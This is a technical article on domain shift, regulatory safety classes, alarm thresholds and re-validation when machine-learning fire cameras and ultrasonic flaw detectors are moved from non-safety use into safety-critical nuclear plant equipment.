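# Reusing machine-learning models from non-safety equipment in safety-critical equipment: domain shift, bounding conditions and re-validation

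## What changes when a working model is given a safety function

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose parameters a computer sets from examples, whereas older software follows rules that an engineer wrote by hand. Industrial plants use such models to read instruments, detect smoke and find flaws in inspection signals. Once a model works in one place, somebody usually proposes using it in another, because copying a file takes far less work than collecting data and training again. Errors in the new place often have worse consequences. If a fire-detection model is moved from a workshop to an area beside the cables of a reactor's shutdown equipment, a missed fire can disable a protection on which the whole plant relies, instead of burning tools. The source setting is the use for which developers built and tested the model, and the target setting is the use to which someone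 wants to move it.

### A fire camera and a flaw detector

In the camera example, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, have built a model to take over the work of fire watches, which people now do on foot. In a US nuclear plant, a fire watch is a trained person who checks an area for fires or for conditions that could start one. Plants post fire watches while a detection or suppression system is out of service and during hazardous work such as welding. Even a "continuous" watch may mean one inspection every 15 minutes, according to Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues (2021) in *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning*; other watches are hourly, every six hours or once a shift. The laboratory, which published their report, says fire watches can cost one plant more than a million dollars a month.

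The Idaho report directly addresses safety use by comparing two applications of computer vision, fire watch and the reading of analogue gauges by camera, with the requirements for digital safety equipment in US plants. In the gauge case, control-room cameras would read dials that operators now check periodically, some of them from an oblique angle. The system would monitor but not actuate anything. To expose gaps, the report assumes the worst case for both applications, in which the camera system replaces safety-related or risk-significant equipment. According to the report, a single portable fire camera would probably get a much simpler review. The report also states that it should not be used as a guideline. It is an early analysis, dated September 2021, and the field has moved a long way since.

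The paper does not follow a model from one particular room to another, so the two rooms here are invented for illustration. The source setting is a maintenance workshop with white overhead lights, a camera three metres up the wall and people present most of the day. If the camera misses a fire, somebody will probably smell it. The target setting is a safety-related room where the plant's operators want to count the camera as the fire watch. It is full of electrical cabinets and cable trays that feed emergency cooling pumps. The light is dim and orange, and the camera hangs higher and looks down a narrow aisle. A fire would probably begin as smouldering insulation behind a cabinet door, and the room may be empty for hours.

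The other example, also hypothetical, is ultrasonic inspection. A technician presses a probe against metal, sends in short pulses of high-frequency sound and records the echoes. Cracks reflect sound, but so do the far wall, the edges of a weld and, more weakly, the grains of the metal. Suppose developers trained a model to tell crack echoes from the rest, using welds in fine-grained carbon steel from a steam line with no safety role. An inspection company now proposes using it on coarse-grained stainless steel welds in a reactor's cooling pipework. Coarser grains scatter more of the sound, which changes both the crack echoes and the background signal.

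### What a test result describes

Developers divide their examples into training, validation and test data. During training, the computer compares the model's outputs with the correct answers, which people have supplied as labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers use the validation data to see when further passes through the training data have stopped helping, so that they can stop before the model merely memorises its examples. They hold back the test data until the end and use them to calculate the published performance figure. According to Al Rashdan and colleagues, test data usually make up 10 to 20 percent of the examples.

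To develop Idaho's fire model, Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza (2021), in *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments*, gathered 12,372 images, half with flames and half without. They randomly assigned 9,898 images to training and 2,474 to testing, then set aside 990 of the training images for validation. The model classified 95.4 percent of the test images correctly, missing 69 images with fire and raising 45 false alarms. Since the test set held about 1,237 images of each kind, the miss rate (the share of images with fire that the model failed to report) was about 5.6 percent, and the false-call rate (the share of images without fire that it reported as fires) was about 3.6 percent.

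Filming fires in enough industrial rooms was not feasible, so Griffel and colleagues took most of their images from a public collection of Flickr photographs and videos, and the rest from datasets that other fire researchers had released. They sought variety, including indoor and outdoor scenes, daylight and low light, people, vehicles and machinery. The 95.4 percent figure is still an average over these images, none of which came from the cable room, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform there.

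Medical researchers have met the same problem with prediction models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to find hip fractures in X-ray images. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means it always ranks a fractured hip above a sound one and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers matched the fractured and sound test cases for age, sex and other patient traits, the score fell to 0.67. When they also matched for hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model stayed the same throughout, and only the selection of test images changed. Van Calster and colleagues therefore call a single outside validation "only a snapshot" of one place, period and way of measuring.

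The word "validated" can mislead. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that the term has no settled meaning and that people may wrongly assume a validated model has been approved. Its meaning also differs between fields, since model developers use validation data for tuning, while safety engineers use "validation" to mean proving that the finished system meets its requirements.

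The point goes into symbols without much trouble. Let $x$ be an input (an image, an ultrasonic trace), $y$ the correct answer and $f$ the model. A loss function $L$ puts a price on each answer that the model gives. The joint distribution $p_T(x,y)$ is the probability of meeting each pair of input and correct answer in the target setting. The target risk is the expected loss over that distribution:

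$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

A test on data from the source setting estimates a different quantity, $R_S(f)$, with the source distribution $p_S$ in place of $p_T$. For a detector that answers yes or no, the expectation reduces to

$$R_T = \pi_T\, m_T\, c_M + (1-\pi_T)\, a_T\, c_F$$

where $\pi_T$ is the share of inputs that show a fire, $m_T$ the miss rate, $a_T$ the false-call rate, and $c_M$ and $c_F$ the costs of a miss and a false call. Put in Idaho's test figures, with half the inputs showing fire and both costs set to 1, and the formula returns 4.6 percent, which is simply the error rate. In another room every symbol on the right-hand side can take a new value.

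### Three ways for the data to shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Domain shift, the more common term in engineering, means the same thing here. To describe what has changed, one can split the joint distribution in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

The left-hand version starts with how often each image occurs and then gives the correct answer for it, while the right-hand version starts with how often fires occur and then describes what they look like.

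Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, orange lamps in the cable room tint every frame but don't change whether a frame shows a flame. A model that classified every possible image correctly would remain accurate under this shift. Real models are reliable only near their training data, and the orange frames may lie well outside it.

Prevalence shift changes $p(y)$ but not $p(x\mid y)$. Half of the images in the Idaho test showed fire, but hardly any frames from a working plant will. The miss rate and the false-call rate stay the same, but the share of alarms that are genuine falls. In the Idaho test, 96 percent of alarms were genuine (1,168 of 1,213). If one frame in 10,000 showed a fire (an invented figure, and surely too high), Bayes' theorem gives about one genuine alarm in 390. False calls would also tend to come in long runs, because frames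 from a fixed camera resemble one another.

Concept shift means that the same input calls for a different answer. In the workshop, the correct label for a welding arc is "no alarm", because people weld there every day, but the same picture should raise an alarm in a cable room where nobody has permission to weld. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) defines concept shift formally for each factorisation of $p(x,y)$. Either $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same or, where the condition produces the appearance, $p(x\mid y)$ changes while $p(y)$ stays the same. The second definition is broader than the everyday idea because it includes cases where no input changes meaning. For example, if cracks in a new steel return unfamiliar echoes that nothing else returns, $p(x\mid y)$ has changed, but the old echoes still mean what they did. The narrower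 sense applies when an echo that meant "crack" in carbon steel is ordinary grain noise in stainless.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows that the same change can meet the definitions of both covariate shift and prevalence shift, and adds an extra condition to keep them apart. The labels are useful because they identify what stays fixed. Covariate and prevalence shift each preserve one conditional distribution, which, according to *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022), makes both relatively easy to treat mathematically. Concept shift provides no such invariance, because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. The move to the cable room involves all three types of shift.

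The scene in the room also changes. Al Rashdan and colleagues observe that in normal operation a plant's equipment mostly sits in fixed views under constant light, but a shutdown brings scaffolding, temporary equipment and many more people. Plants post fire watches largely during shutdowns, when a suppression system is down for repair or somebody is welding. Test footage from a quiet week at full power would therefore not represent the conditions in which fire watches are mostly needed, even if it came from the right camera and room.

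### Safety classes and the graded approach

The camera's regulatory status changes along with its view. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, reserves the term "safety-related" in its glossary for equipment and procedures that a plant relies on during and after design-basis events, the accidents its designers had to provide for. The standard examples of safety-related functions are shutting down the reactor and keeping it safely shut down. Suppliers and plants must develop, verify and maintain safety-related equipment, including software, under an approved quality assurance programme. All other equipment is non-safety-related. For non-safety-related equipment that also carries no particular risk, Al Rashdan and colleagues mention only one specific regulatory requirement, that it must not interfere with safety-related equipment.

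A two-way split is crude because some equipment outside the safety-related class still matters a good deal to safety. Plants identify this equipment with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often chains of failures would damage the reactor core or release radioactivity. Equipment that substantially affects the result is called risk-significant. It may get extra quality measures, but not the full set required for safety-related equipment.

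The US Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 50.69 Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sorts equipment into four classes according to whether it is safety-related and whether losing its function could significantly weaken the plant's layers of defence, reduce its safety margin or increase its risk. A plant that opts in may replace some of the usual requirements for equipment of low significance, even if that equipment is safety-related. The Code's *§ 53.020 Definitions*, published in March 2026 for a newer set of reactor rules, names the in-between category "non-safety-related but safety-significant".

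Engineers use the term "graded approach" for the principle that the worse the consequences of failure, the more rigorous the work should be. For software, Al Rashdan and colleagues point to IEEE 1012, a verification and validation standard with four integrity levels. A plant assigns the level based on the likelihood and consequences of failure, and level 4 corresponds to a nuclear safety-related system. The same fire model, with identical parameters, could be assigned a level near the bottom of the scale in the workshop and level 4 in the cable room.

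### The cost of errors and the demand for evidence

Suppose, against all likelihood, that the two rooms produced identical images. The model would still need a new decision rule. Idaho's network computes a score for "flame" and another for "no flame" and picks the higher, which amounts to an alarm threshold of one half. That is the right threshold if the scores are true probabilities and if a missed fire costs exactly as much as a false alarm. In general, let $q$ be the probability that an image shows a fire. Silence then costs $q\,c_M$ on average and an alarm costs $(1-q)\,c_F$, so the alarm should sound when

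$$q > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold drops from 0.5 to about 0.001. Al Rashdan and colleagues argue similarly, without the algebra, that measures based on the miss rate may be more useful than others because a missed fire puts the plant at greater risk than a false alarm does.

Fires are rare in the cable room, which pushes the best threshold back up. The network's scores are based on a collection in which half the images showed fire. If one frame in 10,000 shows a fire in the cable room and nothing else differs, the odds behind every score shrink by a factor of about 10,000. With the thousandfold cost ratio, the best threshold on the network's original scale is about 0.91, stricter than in the workshop. If the cost ratio were a million, it would be about 0.01. These inputs are invented, and plant staff would struggle to agree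 on the real ones, but the best threshold varies so much with them that one carried over from the workshop could be right only by luck.

A safety function also requires more evidence. In the workshop, a score of 95 percent on web photographs may be enough to justify trying the camera. For a safety-related use, Al Rashdan and colleagues list many further requirements, including acceptance criteria with a documented justification for each numerical threshold, verifiers who took no part in the design, and tests that simulate the worst conditions expected where the equipment will be installed. These worst-case tests sample the target distribution, including its rare conditions. Griffel and colleagues also call for further testing of their own model, because regulators would have to accept it in place of a person. Testing on more web photographs would not provide the missing evidence, because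 a larger sample from the source setting makes the estimate of $R_S$ more precise but leaves $R_T$ as uncertain as before.

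## How a camera model fails in a different room

Light from the lamps reflects off objects in the room and enters a lens. Electronics turn the light into pixels and compress them into a video stream, and software shrinks each frame to the size the model accepts. The model computes a score, and an alarm sounds if the score passes a threshold. When a plant moves the fire model from the workshop to the cable room, the model's parameters stay the same, but nearly everything that produces its input changes.

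### From the lamps to the alarm

Fire detection has long relied on colour. Flame pixels usually contain more red than green and more green than blue, whereas smoke pixels are greyish, with the three values close together. *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell, 2019) describes an early Idaho fire detector that used colour rules of this kind. Under the cable room's orange lamps, a white wall also reflects more red than green and more green than blue, and grey smoke takes on the same tint. A neural network can learn subtler cues than a colour rule, but only from its training pictures, and if few of them show rooms under orange light, little training data supports its scores there. The tint and the dim light are both covariate shift. Cameras compensate for low light with longer exposures, which blur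 movement, and more amplification, which adds speckle.

How a surface looks also depends on where the camera is relative to the lamps. A painted cabinet door can look dull from one side and show a bright reflection from another. The benchmark in *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) therefore contains 120 photographs of each specimen, taken from different angles and under ten lighting settings, with the glare and under-exposed patches left in. A new camera angle is covariate shift as long as the fire stays in view.

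Distance makes the fire smaller. For an ordinary lens, a flame of width $W$ at distance $Z$ covers about

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length expressed in pixels. Take a camera with a 90-degree horizontal view and frames 1,920 pixels wide, for which $f$ is 960. A flame 10 centimetres wide covers 24 pixels at 4 metres and 8 pixels at 12 metres. The model that Griffel and colleagues built accepts images of 400 by 400 pixels. Shrinking the whole frame to that width leaves 5 pixels of flame in the first case and fewer than 2 in the second. Griffel and colleagues planned for flames of different sizes by running filters of three sizes side by side, the largest 5 by 5 pixels, but a flame two pixels wide looks much like a status light on a cabinet. This too is covariate shift, because the tiny flame is still a fire.

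Objects in the room can also hide a fire from the camera completely. In the workshop, nothing stood between the camera and the benches, so a frame of a tidy, empty room meant there was no fire. In the cable room, insulation will sometimes be smouldering behind a cabinet door while the frame shows a quiet aisle. The correct label for the same image is now sometimes different, which is concept shift. Only another camera or another kind of sensor would help, because even a better image classifier would have the same image to work from.

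The camera itself can change the picture in ways that a person watching might barely notice. Many cameras adjust their contrast automatically as the scene changes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that this adjustment could make a detector abruptly lose a drone in thermal video and keep missing it after the contrast had changed. Ordinary video cameras make similar adjustments. Frame rate also matters to any detector that uses movement. Flames flicker at about 10 cycles per second, which a camera can capture at 24 frames per second but not at one. Compression discards faint, low-contrast detail first, including thin smoke. These changes are all covariate shift as long as the fire still leaves some trace in the picture.

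Background objects mostly cause false alarms. In their review of earlier work, Griffel and colleagues mention a neural network that did well overall but raised more false alarms on red, fire-coloured objects and on sunlight that resembled fire. In the cable room, orange cable jackets and indicator lamps could cause false alarms too. A lamp should be classified as "no fire" in both rooms, so this is also covariate shift.

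Haze is harder to interpret because its likely cause depends on the room. In the workshop, a grey plume usually comes from a grinder. Nobody grinds in the cable room, so the same plume there more probably means smoke and should raise an alarm. This is concept shift. A leaking steam pipe would complicate the judgement further, because steam can look like smoke. In their 2021 report on safety uses, Al Rashdan and colleagues also list steam, water spray and oil among the things that could block the camera, and heat, humidity and radiation among those that could degrade its picture. A dirty or damaged lens causes covariate shift.

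Finally, the kind of fire differs. Burning rags in a workshop produce open flames early, whereas overheated cable insulation may smoulder first. The images then show smoke and discolouration instead of flames, so $p(x\mid y)$ changes, which is the broader form of concept shift. The first stage of the 2019 Idaho detector searched each frame for a region with at least 300 flame-coloured pixels, and only a run of ten such frames went on to the neural network. A fire with no visible flame would therefore never have reached the trained network. Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell stated that they did not aim to detect smoke. Idaho National Laboratory's *FSD*, a software package for industrial video, covers both smoke and flames. The NRC has run a separate research programme for electrical cabinets, comparing conventional smoke detectors with more sensitive ones designed to detect a fire at its earliest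 stage.

### Firefighters and other shortcuts

The changes described so far disturb features that the model should use, but a model may also depend on features unrelated to combustion, because training keeps any feature that reduces the error on the examples. In an example from Al Rashdan and colleagues' 2021 report, a model trained on fire images that often show a fireman would start to flag the fireman as fire.

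Suppose firefighters appear in 40 percent of the training images with fire and in 2 percent of those without. Seeing a firefighter then multiplies the odds of fire by 20, so a network can cut its error substantially by recognising helmets and reflective stripes before it has learned much about flames. In the cable room, this shortcut causes both false alarms and missed fires. A worker in similar protective clothing sets off the alarm, and a fire that starts while the room is empty gets a lower score because no firefighter is present.

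A test set drawn at random from the same collection contains the same coincidence, so the shortcut raises the test score too. Al Rashdan and colleagues therefore warn that checking only a model's outputs does not reveal such bias. They recommend adding explainability methods, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the answer.

The shift is covariate because the correct answer for each complete image is the same in both rooms. But the probability of fire given that a firefighter is in the image differs greatly between the rooms, so a model that relies on that feature behaves as it would under concept shift.

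The 2019 Idaho team knew of the problem. They charted the labels attached to their training videos and found that some occurred in both the fire and no-fire groups. For example, firefighters appeared in both groups, which made the model more likely to learn the fire itself. Such overlap guards only against shortcuts based on labelled objects. A model can also use the make of a camera or the style of a video as a shortcut, and nobody labels those.

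The classic demonstration used chest X-rays. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They trained neural networks on images from one or two of these sources, then tested them on unused images from the same sources and on images from the others. Networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital than at their own, though both held up at Indiana. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had the best result of all on its own hospitals, scoring 0.931 on a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance, but it scored only 0.815 at Indiana.

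The explanation was that pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so sorting the pooled images by hospital alone scored 0.861. The networks could have done this, because Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9 percent of the time. They then resampled the data to test whether the difference in prevalence mattered. When both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network did about as well on the Indiana images as on test images from the hospitals it was trained on. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

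Idaho's 2019 training data had a similar structure. The fire videos came from the "Fire" label in the "Science" category of a Google collection, and the no-fire videos came from labels in its "Business & Industrial" category. If the two categories differ in how people typically film and edit, a network could separate the videos partly by style. The results don't show that this happened, but the team's check on labels could not have ruled it out.

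### What Idaho's own experiments tested

The 2019 experiment did include a test on data from outside the training collection. The Google collection, YouTube-8M, stores each second of video as 1,024 numbers extracted by another network, without the pictures themselves. The team chose 663 videos whose labels suggested industrial settings, about half with fire, and used 70 percent for training and 30 percent for validation. For testing, they gathered 62 other videos of industrial scenes, half with fire, from Flickr and from FiSmo, a public collection of emergency footage.

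The team compared three methods. A plain colour rule, which labelled a video "fire" if most of its frames contained at least 1 percent flame-coloured pixels, missed 39 percent of the fire videos and raised no false alarms. A convolutional network, the usual kind for single images, never rose above about 50 percent accuracy in validation, so the team did not test it further. The third method, which combined the colour search with a recurrent network that carries information forward from one frame to the next, reached 98 percent in validation. On the 62 test videos it missed no fires and, according to Al Rashdan and colleagues, raised false alarms on 8 percent of the 31 videos without fire. That percentage must be approximate, since no whole number of videos out of 31 gives it.

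The method missed none of the 31 fire videos, but a sample that small is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 9 percent. It also labelled a video "fire" only when it classified most of the ten-second windows as fire, so the result applies to complete recordings, whereas a fire watch needs an answer in the first minute. For single windows, the miss rate was 5 percent and the false-call rate was 15 percent. The test videos came from different collections than the training videos, but the two sets may not be fully separate. FiSmo takes some of its material from YouTube, as the training collection does, and the 2021 Idaho report warns that developers can't always determine how far open datasets overlap.

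The larger 2021 experiment by Griffel and colleagues had no outside test, because the team pooled the images from every source before splitting them at random. One source was FiSmo, in which the 2019 team had found many videos showing the same pipework from similar angles. Splitting individual images at random can put near-copies on both sides of the split, which makes the test easier than it looks. The 2019 team avoided this by assigning each training video as a whole to one side. Neither experiment used footage from a nuclear plant.

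### Fire detectors on other people's fires

Researchers still often test fire detectors only on images from the collection used to train them. For example, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) evaluates two detectors trained on D-Fire, a public collection, using 4,306 of D-Fire's own test images. Many of D-Fire's images without fire show scenes that people could mistake for fire, which makes the test harder and more useful. But an alarm threshold set on these images suits D-Fire's mix of scenes and would need to be checked again for another room.

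When researchers do test a model on a different image collection from the one it was trained on, the results range from a modest loss of accuracy to collapse. *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026) trained several networks to distinguish images with fire or smoke from images with neither, then tested them on new images from the same collection and on a different collection, FlameVision. The accuracy of ResNet50, a standard network, fell from 94.7 percent on the same collection to 89.7 percent on FlameVision, so its share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.3 percent. ResNet50 was one of the steadier networks, and a modified version of it did best on FlameVision, with 91.9 percent. Both collections show outdoor fires, mostly large ones, so the cable room differs more from the training images than FlameVision does.

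*Eyes on the Environment* (2025) compared several fire and smoke datasets as training data. Networks trained on one called DeepFire scored between 95.8 and 96.5 percent on three outside datasets, but other results in the study showed accuracy of only 15 and 16 percent on two of those three. A good cross-dataset score therefore applies to a particular pair of datasets, and it is risky to assume it will hold for a third.

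How well a model transfers also depends on the direction of the move. In the thermal drone experiments, networks trained on greyscale collections scored below 0.095 out of 1 on the LRDDv3 collection, whereas networks trained on LRDDv3 transferred considerably better to other footage. The amount of training data alone did not explain which collections transferred well. Successfully moving a model from room A to room B is therefore poor evidence that a model trained in B will work in A.

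### Inspection cameras under changed light

Cross-dataset tests change many conditions at once, so they can't isolate the effect of lighting. That requires keeping the objects and defects the same while changing the lighting, which research on visual inspection has done better than research on fire. The usual task in visual inspection is anomaly detection, in which a model trains only on images of defect-free products and then has to find anything that differs from them.

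*Robust Distribution Alignment for Industrial Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2025) applied four synthetic corruptions, including defocus blur and changes in brightness and contrast, to the test images of MVTec AD, a standard collection. A detector named CFLOW-AD scored 91.6 on the clean images, on a ranking scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. It averaged 57.1 on the corrupted images and scored 51.5 on the worst of the four corruptions. On a second collection, its score fell from 77.0 to 57.2. When brightness or contrast changed, another detector tended to mark the whole object or the whole background as defective, and an operator would see at once that something was wrong with the picture.

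Backgrounds have a smaller but still noticeable effect. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds in MVTec AD images with random textures and kept the objects and defects. The scores of popular detectors fell by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, and in some cases their ranking changed. The best detector on plain backgrounds might therefore be the wrong choice for a cluttered bench.

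Synthetic corruption may be harsher or milder than a real change of lamps. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to older image collections because the leading models on those collections differed by less than a percentage point. The new collection covers eight kinds of product, each photographed under at least four lighting conditions, including under-exposure, over-exposure and extra light sources. Researchers submit their models' results to a server run by MVTec, the machine-vision company behind the collection. The server scores the results on two hidden test sets, one with regular lighting and one with mixed lighting.

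The hidden tests make it possible to evaluate newer pretrained vision models fairly. These large networks have learned general visual features from huge numbers of ordinary images, so an inspection model built on them has much less to learn. *Reproducing INP-Former* (Liang and Osorio Rivera, 2026) tested a detector that uses one of them, DINOv2, with its parameters frozen. For each test image, the detector extracts a few "prototypes" of what normal material looks like in that image, tries to rebuild the image's features from them, and marks the places it rebuilds badly. The score measures how much of each defect the model marks while wrongly marking no more than 5 percent of the sound pixels. With the default six prototypes, the score was 34.5 out of 100 under regular lighting and 28.5 under mixed lighting, a relative fall of about 18 percent. With a single prototype, it fell from 37.1 to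 34.0, or about 9 percent.

*SuperAD* (2025) reports that an earlier detector, MSFlow, degraded by 51.1 percent between the same two test sets. If that is a relative fall, as the wording suggests, the DINOv2 detector lost at most about a third as much. Its prototypes may explain part of the difference, because they come from the test image itself and so change with its lighting. The two detectors differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pretraining, and Liang and Osorio Rivera, two students, ran each setting only once. The newer models seem to cope with a change of lamps much better than some older ones did, but their performance still drops.

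The low starting score of 63.4 on MVTec AD 2 matters just as much. On the original MVTec AD, the same method scores 99.7, ranking defective images above sound ones almost perfectly. Liang and Osorio Rivera retrained the model on the new products, which are also harder, so the gap between the scores does not measure domain shift. It does show that a near-perfect benchmark score guarantees little about the next task, even after retraining. The default of six prototypes, which had worked well on the older collections, was a poor choice on the new one. Settings that developers tuned in the source domain are reused along with the model, and they can be wrong in the target domain for the same reasons that the parameters can.

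### How many alarms are real

Prevalence shift, a change in how common faults are, can make the alarms useless even when a move leaves the miss rate and the false-call rate unchanged. The ranking scores above do not measure this effect, because they compare faulty images with sound ones regardless of the proportion of each.

Let the model detect 95 percent of faults and raise a false call on 1 percent of sound images. If $\pi$ is the share of images that show a fault, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are genuine:

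$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

In a workshop test where 1 image in 100 shows a fault, 10,000 images include 100 faults. The model detects 95 of them and raises 99 false alarms on the 9,900 sound images, so about 49 percent of its alarms are genuine. In a safety-related room where 1 image in 10,000 shows a fault, a million images include 100 faults. The model again detects 95 but raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9 percent of its alarms are genuine. For half the alarms in that room to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 sound images to about 1 in 10,500.

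In the workshop, staff who check an alarm find a real fault about half the time. In the other room, they would make about 105 fruitless trips for each useful one. At ten minutes a trip, that is more than 17 hours spent on false alarms. After the first few dozen, most people would finish their current task before going, glance at the video instead, or ask somebody to turn the sensitivity down. These are sensible reactions to an alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100, but each makes a late response to a real fire more likely.

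The share of fires that get a prompt response is therefore the camera's detection rate multiplied by the share of alarms that staff act on promptly. If the camera detects 95 percent of fires and staff act promptly on 80 percent of alarms, only 76 percent of fires get a prompt response. The effective miss rate rises from 5 percent to 24 percent, even though the model hasn't changed. Lowering the sensitivity makes the model itself miss more fires. In their 2021 report, Al Rashdan and colleagues call for written procedures for how staff respond to alarms, and for a way to handle false alarms in any system that receives them. Procedures help, but they don't make an alarm more convincing to staff who have already responded to many false ones.

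A second detector would help more, and the 2019 Idaho team planned to combine their camera with other kinds of fire and smoke sensor for this reason. Suppose a second detector has the same error rates, the two err independently, and the alarm sounds only when both agree. False calls then drop to 1 in 10,000, and about 47 percent of alarms are genuine even in the room where faults are rare. But the miss rate rises from 5 percent to nearly 10, which is a serious drawback in a room where a miss is the worse error. Independence is also doubtful, since a burst of steam could fool a camera and a smoke sensor at the same time.

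## How a flaw detector fails on a different material

An ultrasonic probe detects cracks using sound that travels through the metal, and the metal alters the sound on its way in and on its way back. Moving a flaw detector from carbon steel to coarse-grained stainless steel therefore changes the signal it receives, rather like changing the lens on a camera. Moving a fire-detection camera to another room causes little change of this kind, because the air between the camera and the fire is much the same.

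### From pulse to decision

The probe contains a crystal that vibrates when the instrument applies a short voltage pulse. A wedge under the crystal tilts the sound so that it enters the metal at an angle, often 45 degrees from the vertical. The tilted beam can reach underneath a weld from the side and strike the corner where a crack meets the far, inner wall. Returning sound makes the crystal vibrate again, producing a voltage that the instrument records over time. A crack growing from the inner wall usually gives a strong echo from that corner and a faint one from its tip.

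The instrument works out where an echo came from by timing it. If the sound travels at speed $c$ and angle $\theta$, and the echo returns after time $t$, then

$$s = \frac{ct}{2}, \qquad \text{depth} = s\cos\theta, \qquad \text{sideways distance} = s\sin\theta$$

Both positions are correct only if the sound travelled in a straight line at one known speed. The technician, or a motorised scanner, moves the probe towards the weld and records a trace at each step. Software places the traces side by side and shows loudness as brightness to form an image of one slice through the metal, called a B-scan. Repeating the pass further along the weld gives the next slice.

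A trained analyst normally decides which bright spots are cracks. *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation* (Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer, 2023) describes work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, done for the NRC, that used a convolutional network to make that decision. The software first scaled every slice to the same gain (the instrument's volume setting), cropped out the noise near the surface and the repeat echoes from below, and shrank the image to 400 by 200 points. The network then labelled each slice "flaw" or "non-flaw".

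### What coarse grains do to the beam

Steel consists of small crystals, or grains. In austenitic stainless steel, the speed of sound within a grain depends on its direction relative to the rows of atoms. Neighbouring grains point in different directions, so the speed changes at each boundary and a little of the sound bounces off. How much this matters depends on the grain diameter $D$ compared with the wavelength $\lambda = c/f$, where $f$ is the frequency. As long as the grains are much smaller than the wavelength, the rate at which scattering weakens the beam follows

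$$\alpha \propto D^3 f^4$$

so doubling the grain size multiplies the loss by eight. Rolled and forged steels, which engineers call wrought, have grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across. The losses there are small enough for ordinary inspection.

Cast austenitic stainless steel, used in the main cooling pipes of many pressurised-water reactors, has coarse grains. The NRC's *NDE Reliability Issues for the Examination of CASS Components* (2019), which reviews four decades of work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), cites grains from 0.44 to 26 millimetres across, with medians between 12 and 20 millimetres depending on the casting method. Longitudinal waves, in which the metal moves back and forth along the beam, travel through steel at about 5.8 kilometres per second, so at 2 megahertz their wavelength is 2.9 millimetres. Typical grains are several times larger than this,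 so the formula no longer holds and a single grain can produce its own echo.

PNNL researchers sent longitudinal waves through cast specimens with different grain structures, mapped the sound that came out on the far side, then cut a slice off the specimen and measured again. At 800 kilohertz and 1 megahertz, the signal-to-noise ratio was 10 to 15 decibels lower than in wrought steel, a factor of roughly three to six. A crack echo nine times as strong as the background in wrought steel would be only 1.6 to 3 times as strong in the casting. Long, column-shaped grains split the beam into several parts, while rounder grains scattered it most.

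The same crack therefore returns a fainter and more broken echo, which a detector trained on carbon steel would tend to class as background. The detector can also make the opposite error and mistake reflections from the grains for flaws, which is the narrow form of concept shift. According to the NRC, these reflections can be hard to tell from flaw echoes.

Lower frequencies help because longer waves are less sensitive to the grains. In PNNL's tests, sound at 500 kilohertz lost little of its peak strength, but its position errors were the largest, and a wave 12 millimetres long can miss a small flaw. The NRC report recommends searching at no more than 500 kilohertz for cast walls thicker than about 41 millimetres, and no more than 800 kilohertz for thinner ones. An inspection company reusing a model on cast steel would therefore have to change the probe too, so the model's input data would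 differ in both material and frequency.

Plant records are of limited help in predicting grain structure, because it varies between pipes from the same foundry, and along and around a single pipe. PNNL tried several ways of measuring grain structure from outside an installed pipe, and none was reliable.

### Where the beam bends

A dissimilar-metal weld joins two different metals, for example a carbon-steel nozzle to a stainless-steel pipe with a nickel alloy as filler. Leskelä, in *Improvement of ultrasonic testing of dissimilar metal welds*, lists what makes these joints hard to inspect: complicated shapes, internal boundaries, large grains, and weld metal whose properties depend on direction. Where sound crosses from one metal into another at an angle, it bends according to

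$$\frac{\sin\theta_1}{c_1} = \frac{\sin\theta_2}{c_2}$$

Sound travels at slightly different speeds in carbon and stainless steel, but the difference bends a 45-degree beam by only a degree or two. Weld metal can bend the beam more, because its grains grow long as the weld cools and make the sound curve.

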